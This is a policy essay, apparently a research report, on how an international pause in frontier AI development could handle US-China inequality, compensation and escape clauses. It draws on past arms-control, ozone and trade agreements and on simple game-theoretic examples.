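The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, the journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

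Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how this ratio might change. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, the US advantage peaks at seven to one in 2027 and falls to five or three to one by 2030. Strict enforcement of export controls would raise the 2027 ratio to twelve to one. By 2030 it could be anywhere from five to seventeen to one, depending on how many chips China can make.

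If a pause froze models but let both countries keep building data centres, the leader could resume the race with a larger lead than it had when the pause began.

On the other hand, China has stayed roughly the same distance behind since 2023 despite racing, so a freeze would take away a chance to catch up that it hasn't yet managed to use. Part of its progress also depends on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They argue for estimating the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down, since China would then have less to copy.

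### What each side means by equality

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries, regardless of size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. A UN General Assembly resolution that China sponsored in 2024 uses the word "non-discriminatory", but to describe the business environment for AI.

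These texts call for equal opportunity rather than equal restraint. A freeze would treat China equally but still deny it the development it claims a right to. A cap that China could build up to would fit its position better. The initiative also calls for AI to stay under human control, so some kind of limit on safety grounds would be consistent with it.

The United States openly seeks superiority over other countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Rhodium Group, even Americans who want to slow down end up favouring tight controls on China. They reason that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too.

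The two governments have accepted an equal rule when it did not change their relative positions in the AI race. For example, AsiaOne reported in November that both had promised to keep humans in military decisions that use AI.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for keeping America's lead. It compares a 2028 in which America has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling its models with one in which those laboratories have caught up or moved ahead. Anthropic thinks the first path could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety work. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

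Anthropic's worry about a close race is consistent with Gan's finding that closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a secret advance. Anthropic also claims that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, which is more doubtful. A large advantage gives Washington more to bargain with, but it also makes a freeze less attractive to Beijing. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, so tighter controls would help its business.

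In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't agree to a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious target is China's computing power. Such a threat could make second place in a pause more acceptable to China by worsening its prospects in a race.

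But too strong a threat would undermine the deal it was meant to produce. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating will restart development only if it expects to win more than a third of the control in the resumed race; otherwise it prefers to keep waiting. If throttling pushed China below a third, China couldn't credibly threaten to restart in response to American cheating, and would have to trust the United States to comply. The threat also wouldn't make second place temporary, which is what Goldstein and Salib say China cares about.

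In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist describes mentioning American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply suggests there may be little trust.

China may want superintelligence less than Americans suppose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. If that's right, Beijing would give up fairly little by accepting a ban on superintelligence. But the same work warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

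### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits for the major naval powers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, compared with 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but settled for 60%. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators and knew how low they would go.

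A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships and gave Japan about 70% overall, with parity in submarines. Months later an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next conference it demanded the same upper limit for every fleet, and walked out in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused.

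The change in Japan's foreign policy explains the timing of its withdrawal better than the ratio does. The terms had become slightly more favorable to Japan by the time it left, but its foreign policy had changed completely. The army had seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan had announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and a government set on expansion had less use for any limit. Still, the ratio had insulted many Japanese officers and given the navy's hardliners a cause, and this resentment probably made it easier to win support for withdrawal at home.

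An equal treaty would not have been available in 1922 either. The United States could have built far more ships than Japan, whose navy already took up about a third of the national budget, so it had no reason to offer parity. Japan's navy minister accepted the ratio partly because an unlimited race would have left his country further behind. The unequal terms made the agreement possible, but they also gave later governments a grievance they could use against it.

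### One treaty with two classes, another with one

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, without a deadline, and members may share in civilian nuclear technology.

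Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused, calling it discriminatory, and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. China made the same criticism as India for years, then joined in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

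The five recognised nuclear powers would never have signed a treaty that made them disarm by a fixed date, so any treaty probably had to have two classes of member. But the treaty may be only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. The United States protected Germany and Japan through alliances, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. The inequality still causes resentment. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear power has joined it, but its supporters have stayed in the older treaty.

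The treaty's cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could hurry to test a bomb and qualify. A pause that let countries keep their existing models would also need a cut-off date in the past, or developers would rush to finish their largest training runs before the pause began.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to destroy its whole stockpile. The United States destroyed the last of its weapons in July 2023, which completed the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. This is good evidence that powerful states will sometimes accept the same rule as everyone else. But chemical weapons had limited military value, especially to countries with nuclear weapons, so the strongest members gave up little. The equal rule also didn't prevent cheating. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American strikes and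 later used chemical weapons again.

Equality also depends on what a treaty covers. Egypt has refused to join the convention as long as Israel has nuclear weapons. China could likewise object to a treaty that limited AI models equally but did not address America's lead in chips.

### Equal ceilings in US–Soviet arms control

The first US–Soviet limits on offensive missiles, in 1972, were unequal. They froze launchers at roughly existing numbers, about 2,350 for the Soviet Union and 1,700 for the United States. American negotiators accepted fewer because their country was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Senators disliked looking inferior, and Congress asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits. In 1974 the two leaders agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each country.

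Equal ceilings then became the norm. The 1979 treaty that adopted them never took effect, though both countries roughly observed its limits for several years. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and lasted until February 2026.

The equal number probably helped win support in parliaments. But the two arsenals were already comparable when negotiators wrote parity into a treaty, so neither side had to give up a decisive lead. This is weak support for an equal cap between countries with very unequal capabilities. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is more encouraging, because both countries eliminated theirs even though the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 and the United States only 846.

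China has stayed out of these limits. In 2020, when the American arsenal was nearly twenty times as large as China's, a senior Chinese arms-control official said China would gladly join talks if the United States first came down to its level. The objection can't have been only about numbers, since an equal ceiling at the American level would have left China room to build. Inspections are riskier for a country with few weapons, because an enemy that learns where they are might destroy them all. A country with a few large AI sites could have the same fear. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Trump still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons when he met Xi and Putin in November.

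### Ten extra years under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-damaging chemicals per person. During the delay, they could increase their use as long as they stayed below that level. Afterward, they had to meet the same targets as everyone else. Rich countries stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons, the most important group of these chemicals, for nearly all uses by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

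The delay wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for the costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. That sequence suggests the fund mattered more than the delay, although the threat of losing trade with members was also growing.

The unequal terms don't seem to have made the treaty unstable. Scientists later traced a rise in emissions of one banned chemical mostly to eastern China, but the rise began after 2012, when the ban already applied to every country, and ended within a few years. The easier terms probably caused little resentment because they had an end date and because countries qualified based on their consumption rather than by being named. Neither the naval ratio nor the nuclear treaty gave the lower-ranked countries a date when they would become equal.

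### Compensating the follower

The simplest way to keep one rule for everyone without freezing the ranking is to set a common cap and let the follower build up to it. Japan asked for this in 1936, and the leaders' refusal shows the difficulty, which is that the follower's gain is the leader's loss. Such a cap also produces evenly matched rivals, which in Gan's model are the hardest to keep in a pause. Setting the cap slightly above the leader's current level might reduce the leader's loss, but the rivals would still end up evenly matched.

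The leader could instead keep its advantage and share the benefits. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in which an American company has built an AI that can do almost all remote work and China threatens war if development continues. Inspectors would mostly monitor the United States, which in this scenario has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China might get the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains.

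Giving China older models as compensation would be fairly safe. China could distil them, but that would mainly bring its own models closer to a level the leader had already passed, and the pause would forbid training beyond the cap.

Selling chips to China would be a more valuable concession, but a more dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that China gains something while the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. But more chips in China would leave the United States less time to respond to a secret advance. American critics also object in principle. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) says that a government can't claim to be winning the race while "handing your competitor the tools to catch up".

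Renting computing power avoids part of this problem. In Rhodium Group's first scenario, Chinese customers rent it from American cloud companies, which could watch for forbidden training runs and cut off a customer that started one. China would then depend on a service the United States could withdraw, and Beijing is trying to reduce that kind of dependence.

The timing of the leader's payment matters as much as the method. Suppose that, with Gan's payoffs, a freeze leaves the leader with 70% of control and the follower with 30%, while each expects half from a race. Without compensation, the follower would be too tempted to cheat. The table shows the smallest payment that would keep it from cheating on the first day of the pause, in the model's units, where racing is worth 1.0 to each country.

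| When the leader pays | Payment needed | Leader's payoff after paying it and the cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, if the follower has complied | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| During the pause, stopping if inspectors find a breach | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| All at the start | 1.55 | −0.67 |

A payment at the start helps the follower join and pay for inspections, but it doesn't discourage cheating, because the follower keeps the money either way. The leader would also rather race than pay as much as a payment at the start would require. By the end of the pause, a successful breakout would be obvious, so a payment then rewards only a country that kept the pause, and a much smaller sum is enough.

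If the leader pays late, the follower has to trust it to pay. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two civilian nuclear reactors, with a target date of 2003, in exchange for freezing its weapons programme. Builders poured the first concrete only in 2002. The deal collapsed within months amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and the reactors were never finished. A leader could make its promise more believable by placing the money with a third country before the pause began and letting inspectors decide when to release it.

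## Why agreements include exceptions

Compensation can give a government a reason to keep to an unequal pause, but it may not be enough in an emergency. A war scare, a wave of cyber-attacks or an epidemic could suddenly make a forbidden training run look more valuable than any payment. If the pause has no exceptions, the government must either go without the run or break the agreement.

An *escape clause* lets a party suspend an obligation for a time, under stated conditions, without leaving the treaty. Most trade agreements have one. The version in trade law, the *safeguard*, lets a government temporarily protect a domestic industry when a surge of imports seriously damages it. In several economic models, an agreement lasts longer with an escape clause than without one.

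### Tariffs that rise with the temptation

In *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990), two countries trade one good, and the amount they would trade without tariffs changes from year to year. Each is tempted to impose a tariff because that would push down the price its partner receives. It holds back because the partner would respond with permanently high tariffs. The expected loss from that tariff war is the same every year, but the gain from imposing a tariff is larger in years when the countries trade more.

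Let *V* be the amount the countries would trade this year without tariffs, and set the slope of demand in the model to 1. A country that abandons free trade and charges the tariff that benefits it most gains *V*²/6. If both countries already charge an agreed tariff *t*, a country that breaks the agreement gains only (*V* − 2*t*)²/6, because there is less trade to exploit.

Suppose future cooperation is worth 0.06 to each country. Free trade then holds as long as *V* is no more than 0.6, because the gain from cheating reaches 0.06 at that point. In a year when *V* is 0.8, a country would gain 0.107 by cheating, so a strict free-trade pact would break. But if the agreement lets both countries charge a tariff of 0.1 that year, the gain falls to (0.8 − 0.2)²/6, or 0.06, and both comply. They trade 0.7 instead of 0.8, which is still much better than the 0.4 they would trade in a tariff war.

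Bagwell and Staiger also found that the same import surge calls for a larger exception in a market that is usually stable than in one that often fluctuates. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested the theory on American antidumping and safeguard tariffs. When import growth was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a new tariff was 35% higher. This fits the model, but it would also happen if import surges made industries lobby harder.

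Exceptions work in the trade model partly because surges in trade are temporary, so the tariff can come down again when trade falls. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the temptation to cheat keeps growing as chips accumulate. Exceptions that raised the cap a little each time the temptation grew would gradually end the pause.

### An escape clause with a price

Both countries in Bagwell and Staiger's model can see how much they trade, so neither can falsely claim a surge in trade. But a government knows how hard its own industries are lobbying it this year, while its partner doesn't, and neither knows what the pressure will be in later years. If using an exception carried no penalty, a government could claim a crisis whenever compliance was inconvenient.

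Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model a trade agreement in which a government can, in each period, comply, break the agreement for good, or suspend its obligation and pay a penalty that both sides agreed on in advance.

Suppose continued cooperation is worth 2 to a party, which would gain 0.7 by breaking the rules in a normal year and 3 in a crisis. Under a strict pact, it complies in normal years, because 0.7 is less than the 2 it would lose. In the first crisis, it breaks the rules, because 3 is more than 2, and the pact ends.

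Now add an escape clause that costs 1.5 to use. In a normal year, using it would gain 0.7 and cost 1.5, so the party complies. In a crisis it has three options:

- Complying leaves it with the 2 from future cooperation.
- Breaking the pact gives it 3 and nothing afterwards.
- Using the clause gives it 3 − 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

It uses the clause, pays, and goes back to complying when the crisis ends. Other prices work less well:

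| Price of escape | Normal year | Crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies | Breaks the pact | Pact ends in the first crisis |
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | Pact lasts but restrains nobody |
| 1.5 | Complies | Escapes and pays | Pact lasts and restrains the party in normal years |
| 2.5 | Complies | Breaks the pact | Pact ends in the first crisis |

Any price between 0.7 and 2 gives the result in the third row. Below 0.7, members gain by escaping even in a normal year. Above 2, they lose less by breaking the pact than by paying to stay in it.

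The difference between the first and third rows grows with the number of parties. If one breach releases everyone, a crisis ends a large strict pact sooner than a small one, just as a false alarm does. An escape clause would let the other parties continue. But if each of ten parties had a 10% chance of a crisis every year, an average of one party a year would use the clause. That might be tolerable if each country's restraint helps a little, but not if a single developer can undo the effect of everyone else's restraint.

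A party that suspends its obligations pays the penalty because the others would treat suspension without payment as a breach. The treaty's institution only has to verify the payment and report it to the other parties, so no world government is needed to collect it. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, even impatient governments can keep cooperating if the penalty is low enough, because a government that cares less about the future will give up less to preserve the agreement.

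An escape clause may also make the first agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued that governments bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they'll have to live with its terms for longer. If they can suspend an obligation later, a bad bargain does them less harm. But Rosendorff and Milner assume that the two countries are identical. Governments that can get through most crises without suspending their obligations will want a higher penalty for doing so than governments that can't, so they'll have to bargain over the penalty too.

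Trade law offers some evidence that governments use an exception less when they must compensate others for using it. Under GATT, a government that used the safeguard clause owed compensation to the exporters it hurt, or faced retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They preferred *antidumping* duties, extra charges on goods that foreign companies sell for less than they charge at home or less than the goods cost to make. These require no compensation, and governments had used them more than two thousand times since 1970. The two measures have different legal tests, so compensation isn't the only possible reason for this very large gap.

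Escape clauses can also become too hard to use. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* argues that WTO rulings against many safeguards weakened the escape clause, which made it harder for the largest traders to keep cooperating.

### Whether flexibility leads to more cooperation

In the models, governments promise more if they have a way out. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this prediction in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* by comparing countries that had a domestic antidumping law with countries that didn't. Such a law lets a government use antidumping measures, which Kucik and Reinhardt consider the WTO's main source of flexibility.

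Joining the WTO also makes a country more likely to adopt an antidumping law, so Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical model that allowed for influence in both directions. In this model, countries with a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO. These countries also accepted tighter legal ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

This is the best direct evidence for the theory, but it has a selection problem that is hard to remove completely. A government determined to open its markets might pass an antidumping law to calm industries that object. Its determination would then explain both the law and the lower tariffs. Statistical corrections can deal with this only if researchers find something that affects whether a country adopts the law but doesn't otherwise affect its trade policy.

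Studies of how countries *use* antidumping are less encouraging. Moore and Zanardi (2009), in *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?*, followed 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004. If antidumping worked as a safety valve for protectionist pressure, countries that used it should have found it easier to keep cutting tariffs. They found no support for this, and past use may even have slowed the cuts.

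*Trade Liberalization and Antidumping* (Moore and Zanardi, 2011) examined whether governments that cut tariffs replaced them with antidumping duties. It covered 29 developing and six developed countries between 1991 and 2002, and found this substitution only in a small group of developing countries that used antidumping heavily.

These findings can be consistent with Kucik and Reinhardt's, because an escape clause may persuade a government to join and promise more, even though using the clause frequently undoes some of what the government promised. A pause would face the same trade-off, so its members should judge an escape clause by how often parties use it as well as by how many countries it attracts.

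Pelc's *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) suggests another reason for caution about Kucik and Reinhardt's result. Many WTO members charge tariffs far below their legal ceilings, and some could immediately more than double their protection without breaking a commitment, while others have almost no room to raise tariffs. Pelc argues that more flexibility isn't always better, because countries must give something up both to obtain it and to use it. He also treats tariff ceilings, antidumping and similar remedies, and exchange rates as substitutes for one another. A country with an antidumping law might accept a lower ceiling because it no longer needs the extra room to raise tariffs. That could explain part of the result without any increase in cooperation, but not the lower tariffs that countries actually charged.

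*The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (Kucik, 2010) examines 330 trade agreements signed since 1960 and finds that at least two-thirds limited the use of safeguards and antidumping duties, usually by capping their size or length. Kucik's explanation is that these exceptions help some domestic industries and hurt others. Companies that compete with imports want exceptions that are easy to use, while exporters want strict rules because they lose customers when a foreign government uses an exception.

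Two agreements that Turkey made in 1998 show why it is hard to separate cause from effect. Turkey agreed with both Slovakia and Hungary to abolish industrial tariffs within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all five common types of escape, while the Hungarian one restricted only two. So a government can make deep cuts under strict rules. But Hungary imported $64 million of goods from Turkey that year, compared with Slovakia's $20 million, and might have refused a stricter agreement. If flexibility goes to the governments that most need it, comparing flexible agreements with rigid ones may understate how much flexibility helps.

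### When a suspension can't be undone

A government can lower an emergency tariff once the crisis passes, but it keeps whatever it gained from a training run, so the penalty for using an escape clause has to be higher in an AI pause. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one suspension also gives a party a lasting head start worth 1, because its rivals kept pausing while it trained. Using the clause in a normal year now gains the party 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. A penalty of 1.5 would no longer deter it from inventing an emergency, so the penalty has to be above 1.7.

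How high the payment can go depends on when the party makes it. If the party pays before it starts training, its alternative is to break the pact openly, in which case its rivals start training too and it gets no head start. In a crisis it would therefore pay up to 3, which is the 2 from future cooperation plus the 1 from the head start. If it pays afterwards, it already has the head start and keeps it whether or not it pays. It would lose only the 2 from future cooperation by not paying, so it will pay at most 2.

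| Lasting head start from one suspension | Workable price, paid first | Workable price, paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as with a tariff | 0.7 to 2 | 0.7 to 2 |
| 1 | 1.7 to 3 | 1.7 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 3.5 | None |

A pause agreement should therefore require a party to give something up before it uses an exception, and should compensate parties for complying only after they have done so. Both rules avoid depending on a party that already has what it wanted. A party seeking an exception could, for example, hand over computing power to a neutral site before inspectors unlock its remaining chips for the training run. It could also accept a lower cap in later years, but it might not honour that cap once it had finished the run.

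Even a large payment for using an exception might not satisfy the other parties. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government tolerates its partner's use of an exception because it may need to use one itself later. That reasoning fails if the first use puts one party permanently ahead. Payment also wouldn't undo an accident during the training run.

Arms-control treaties rarely allow temporary suspensions. Rosendorff and Milner note that the treaties on anti-missile defences and medium-range missiles, and most of the 1970s agreements on long-range weapons, had no such clause, though some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that a country can't easily give back a military advantage.

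An escape clause is safer if it excludes training. In an emergency, a government could use reserve chips to run existing models, for example to find and fix the software flaws that attackers were exploiting. When the emergency ended, inspectors would lock the chips again. The government would keep whatever its models had produced, but it wouldn't have a more capable model.

Such a clause works only if it meets enough of the need. Suppose running existing models provides half of what a party wants in a crisis, worth 1.5 instead of 3. If the party uses the clause, it gets 1.5 plus the 2 from keeping the pact, minus the penalty for using the clause. Breaking the pact gets it 3, so it will stay in if the penalty is below 0.5. If existing models met less than a third of the need, the party would break the pact even if there were no penalty for using the clause. The clause would also do little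 for a government whose emergency was that a rival seemed to be training in secret, because that calls for an inspection and a response to any breach.

### Relaxing a pause and leaving it

Escape clauses deal with temporary emergencies. A pause also needs rules for ending when it has served its purpose, and for members who want to leave before then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the cap on training when the parties meet it, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement.

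Past treaties offer few models for either. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including several on nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons and the Paris climate agreement. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out what happens when one country wants to leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. Accuracy and ease of verification conflict most. Everyone can verify a fixed end date, but AI might still be dangerous on that date, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough. Accidents involving existing AI systems are fairly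 easy to count, but a low count is weak evidence about the danger from more capable systems. A party that wanted to prolong the pause could also cause accidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The pause would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

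This plan gives the least cautious government considerable power. Extending the pause requires agreement, so a government that wanted to resume could reject both the conditions and the extension, then wait for the pause to expire. If the pause instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, the most cautious government would have the veto. Finke suggests a variation in which a chosen group of parties decides for everyone. This would weaken either veto, but the parties would have to agree on the group before the pause began.

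A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond.

Four months' notice is fairly short compared with other treaties. According to Finke, it falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010, so most of those agreements required longer. The notice periods in Finke's own survey range from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty. Under the naval treaty, one country's notice ended the agreement for everyone, so Japan's notice in 1934 also released Britain and the United States.

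A short notice period protects members from outsiders but leaves them more exposed to a member that is leaving. With only four months' notice, the others might not be ready to resume development when it does, especially if it prepared before giving notice. They would be safer if inspectors stayed until the notice period ended.

The "extraordinary events" condition is also loose, because the country that wants to leave decides whether such events have occurred. The United States left the treaty on anti-missile defences in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later, citing hostile American policy, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

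Partly because of such disputes, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That would remove an easy excuse for leaving, but a government in a severe enough crisis would have no lawful way to act. Finke acknowledges that giving governments too little freedom makes violations more likely.

The plan also doesn't let members suspend their obligations temporarily. A government facing a six-month emergency would have to withdraw to deal with it, even if it wanted to keep pausing afterwards. An escape clause limited to existing models would let it remain a member.

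## How trade exceptions were abused, and what limited the abuse

A government may falsely claim an emergency to escape a rule it dislikes. Trade negotiators have tried to prevent this since 1947 with strict tests, equal treatment, time limits and the threat of retaliation. When they made one exception hard to use, governments usually switched to an easier one.

### The conditions of Article XIX

GATT's safeguard clause, Article XIX, lets a government suspend a tariff promise if imports of a product rise, at least relative to domestic production, and cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers. The rise must result from the promise and from developments that the negotiators didn't foresee. The government has to consult the exporting countries and may restrict trade only as much and for as long as the injury requires. If they can't agree on compensation, the exporting countries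 may withdraw concessions of equal value.

At first, governments judged one another leniently. In December 1950 the United States withdrew a concession on women's fur felt hats, and Czechoslovakia complained. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide to the clause's history, reports that a GATT working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt because the data didn't clearly show whether American hatmakers had suffered serious injury. The working party also accepted that negotiators could expect hat fashions to change but couldn't have foreseen how much this change would help imports.

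Safeguards were meant to be temporary but often lasted for years. *The Outcome of the Uruguay Round* (1994), a study by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, found that 63 of the 151 safeguards introduced since 1950 had lasted more than four years and two had lasted more than thirty.

UNCTAD gives three reasons why governments nevertheless came to avoid the clause. A government that used it had to restrict imports from every exporter, including those that hadn't contributed to the surge. It also owed compensation or faced retaliation, so protecting one industry could hurt another. And many industries that wanted protection couldn't have shown serious injury.

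### Voluntary export restraints

Governments turned instead to *voluntary export restraints*, under which an exporting country agrees to limit its own sales. Exporting countries often agreed under pressure, but they also got something in return. Suppose country B sells country A 100 tonnes of steel at $1,000 a tonne and makes a profit of $50 on each tonne. A wants to reduce these imports to 80 tonnes, which would raise the price in A to $1,100 a tonne.

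| | B's sales (tonnes) | B's profit per tonne | B's total profit | Revenue for A's government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Safeguard tariff of $100 a tonne | 80 | $50 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Export restraint | 80 | $150 | $12,000 | $0 |

A's steelmakers get the same protection from the restraint as from the tariff. A's government gives up $8,000 in revenue, but it doesn't have to prove injury, compensate anyone or restrict other exporters. B's steelmakers earn more than they did under free trade. A's steel buyers pay for all of this, and they can't bring a case under a trade treaty.

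Sykes (2004), in *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards*, describes how American carmakers asked for a safeguard and lost because the US International Trade Commission found that imports weren't the most important cause of their trouble. The US government obtained an export restraint from Japan anyway, so the industry got protection despite failing the legal test for the exception.

Governments introduced 35 safeguards between 1980 and 1987, according to GATT figures that UNCTAD cites. In April 1988, 191 export restraints were in force, on products from cars and steel to shoes. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the first figure counts new measures over eight years and the second counts those in force on one date.

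These restraints broke GATT's rules. In a 1984 note that the WTO guide quotes, GATT's director-general called them "clearly contrary to the present rules" and said they had escaped scrutiny only because no government had formally asked for it. The two governments that agreed to a restraint had no reason to complain about it.

Sometimes a third government challenged an arrangement between two others. After Japan and the United States made an arrangement on semiconductors, Japan began monitoring the prices of chips that its companies sold in other countries, and the Europeans complained. Japan replied that its measures weren't legally binding. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that they still broke the rules because they restricted exports.

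### Antidumping duties as a substitute

Governments also got around Article XIX with antidumping duties, which they used far more often than safeguards. These duties apply to particular foreign companies, so a government can use them against one country's exports without restricting imports from other countries.

The legal test is also easier to meet, because a government has to show only "material" injury rather than serious injury. UNCTAD explains that the standard is lower because dumping is supposed to be unfair. But Sykes (1997), in *International Trade*, reports a consensus among scholars that antidumping law generally reduces welfare. He also cites research showing that officials' accounting methods often bias them towards finding dumping.

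One of these methods is *zeroing*. Suppose a company makes two sales abroad, one $10 below its home price and one $10 above. On average it isn't dumping. An official who uses zeroing counts the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, and finds average dumping of $5. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, later ruled against zeroing in a series of cases. *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* (Goldstein and Sykes, 2025) lists those rulings among the reasons the United States turned against the court.

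### Whether a safeguard may single out one exporter

Trade negotiators argued for forty years about *selectivity*, meaning whether a government could apply a safeguard to one exporter or had to apply it to all of them. That argument is the closest precedent for a dispute over non-discriminatory exceptions to a pause.

Suppose A imports 50 tonnes of steel from B and 30 from C. B's sales have risen from 20 tonnes, while C's haven't changed. A wants to reduce the total to 60 tonnes.

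| | B may sell | C may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cut of one quarter | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Selective cut | 30 | 30 |

Under the equal cut, C loses a quarter of its exports because of a surge it had nothing to do with. This was the best argument for selectivity. Its supporters added that governments would lower tariffs more willingly if they could restrict imports only from the countries behind a surge.

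The argument against letting A restrict only B was that A will choose a weak target if it can, whereas restricting everyone will draw complaints from everyone, including countries strong enough to retaliate. Restricting only B also lets other exporters replace B's steel, so A may soon need more restrictions.

The text of Article XIX doesn't settle whether safeguards must apply to all members equally. At a conference in Havana in 1947–48, negotiators agreed on a note that safeguards "must not discriminate against imports from any Member country". They attached it to the charter of a trade organisation that never came into being, and never copied it into GATT. GATT's *Modalities of Application of Article XIX* (1978) recounts several later attempts to settle the matter. When Japan applied to join in the 1950s, some members wanted the right to restrict Japanese goods alone. They didn't get it,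 but many of them refused to apply GATT to Japan until it accepted special safeguards in separate agreements.

Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed putting the Havana note into GATT in 1954–55 but withdrew the proposal for lack of support. By the Tokyo Round of 1973–79, their position had apparently changed. An economist quoted in a Commonwealth text wrote that the Scandinavians now thought Article XIX already permitted selectivity because nothing in it forbade it.

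Around the same time, the European Community openly tested the rule by restricting imports of black-and-white televisions into Britain from South Korea alone. At a meeting in March 1978, many governments called this a clear breach. The Community lifted the restriction in 1979, after it had obtained an export restraint covering the same trade. Protests from other members therefore led it to replace visible discrimination with a less visible kind.

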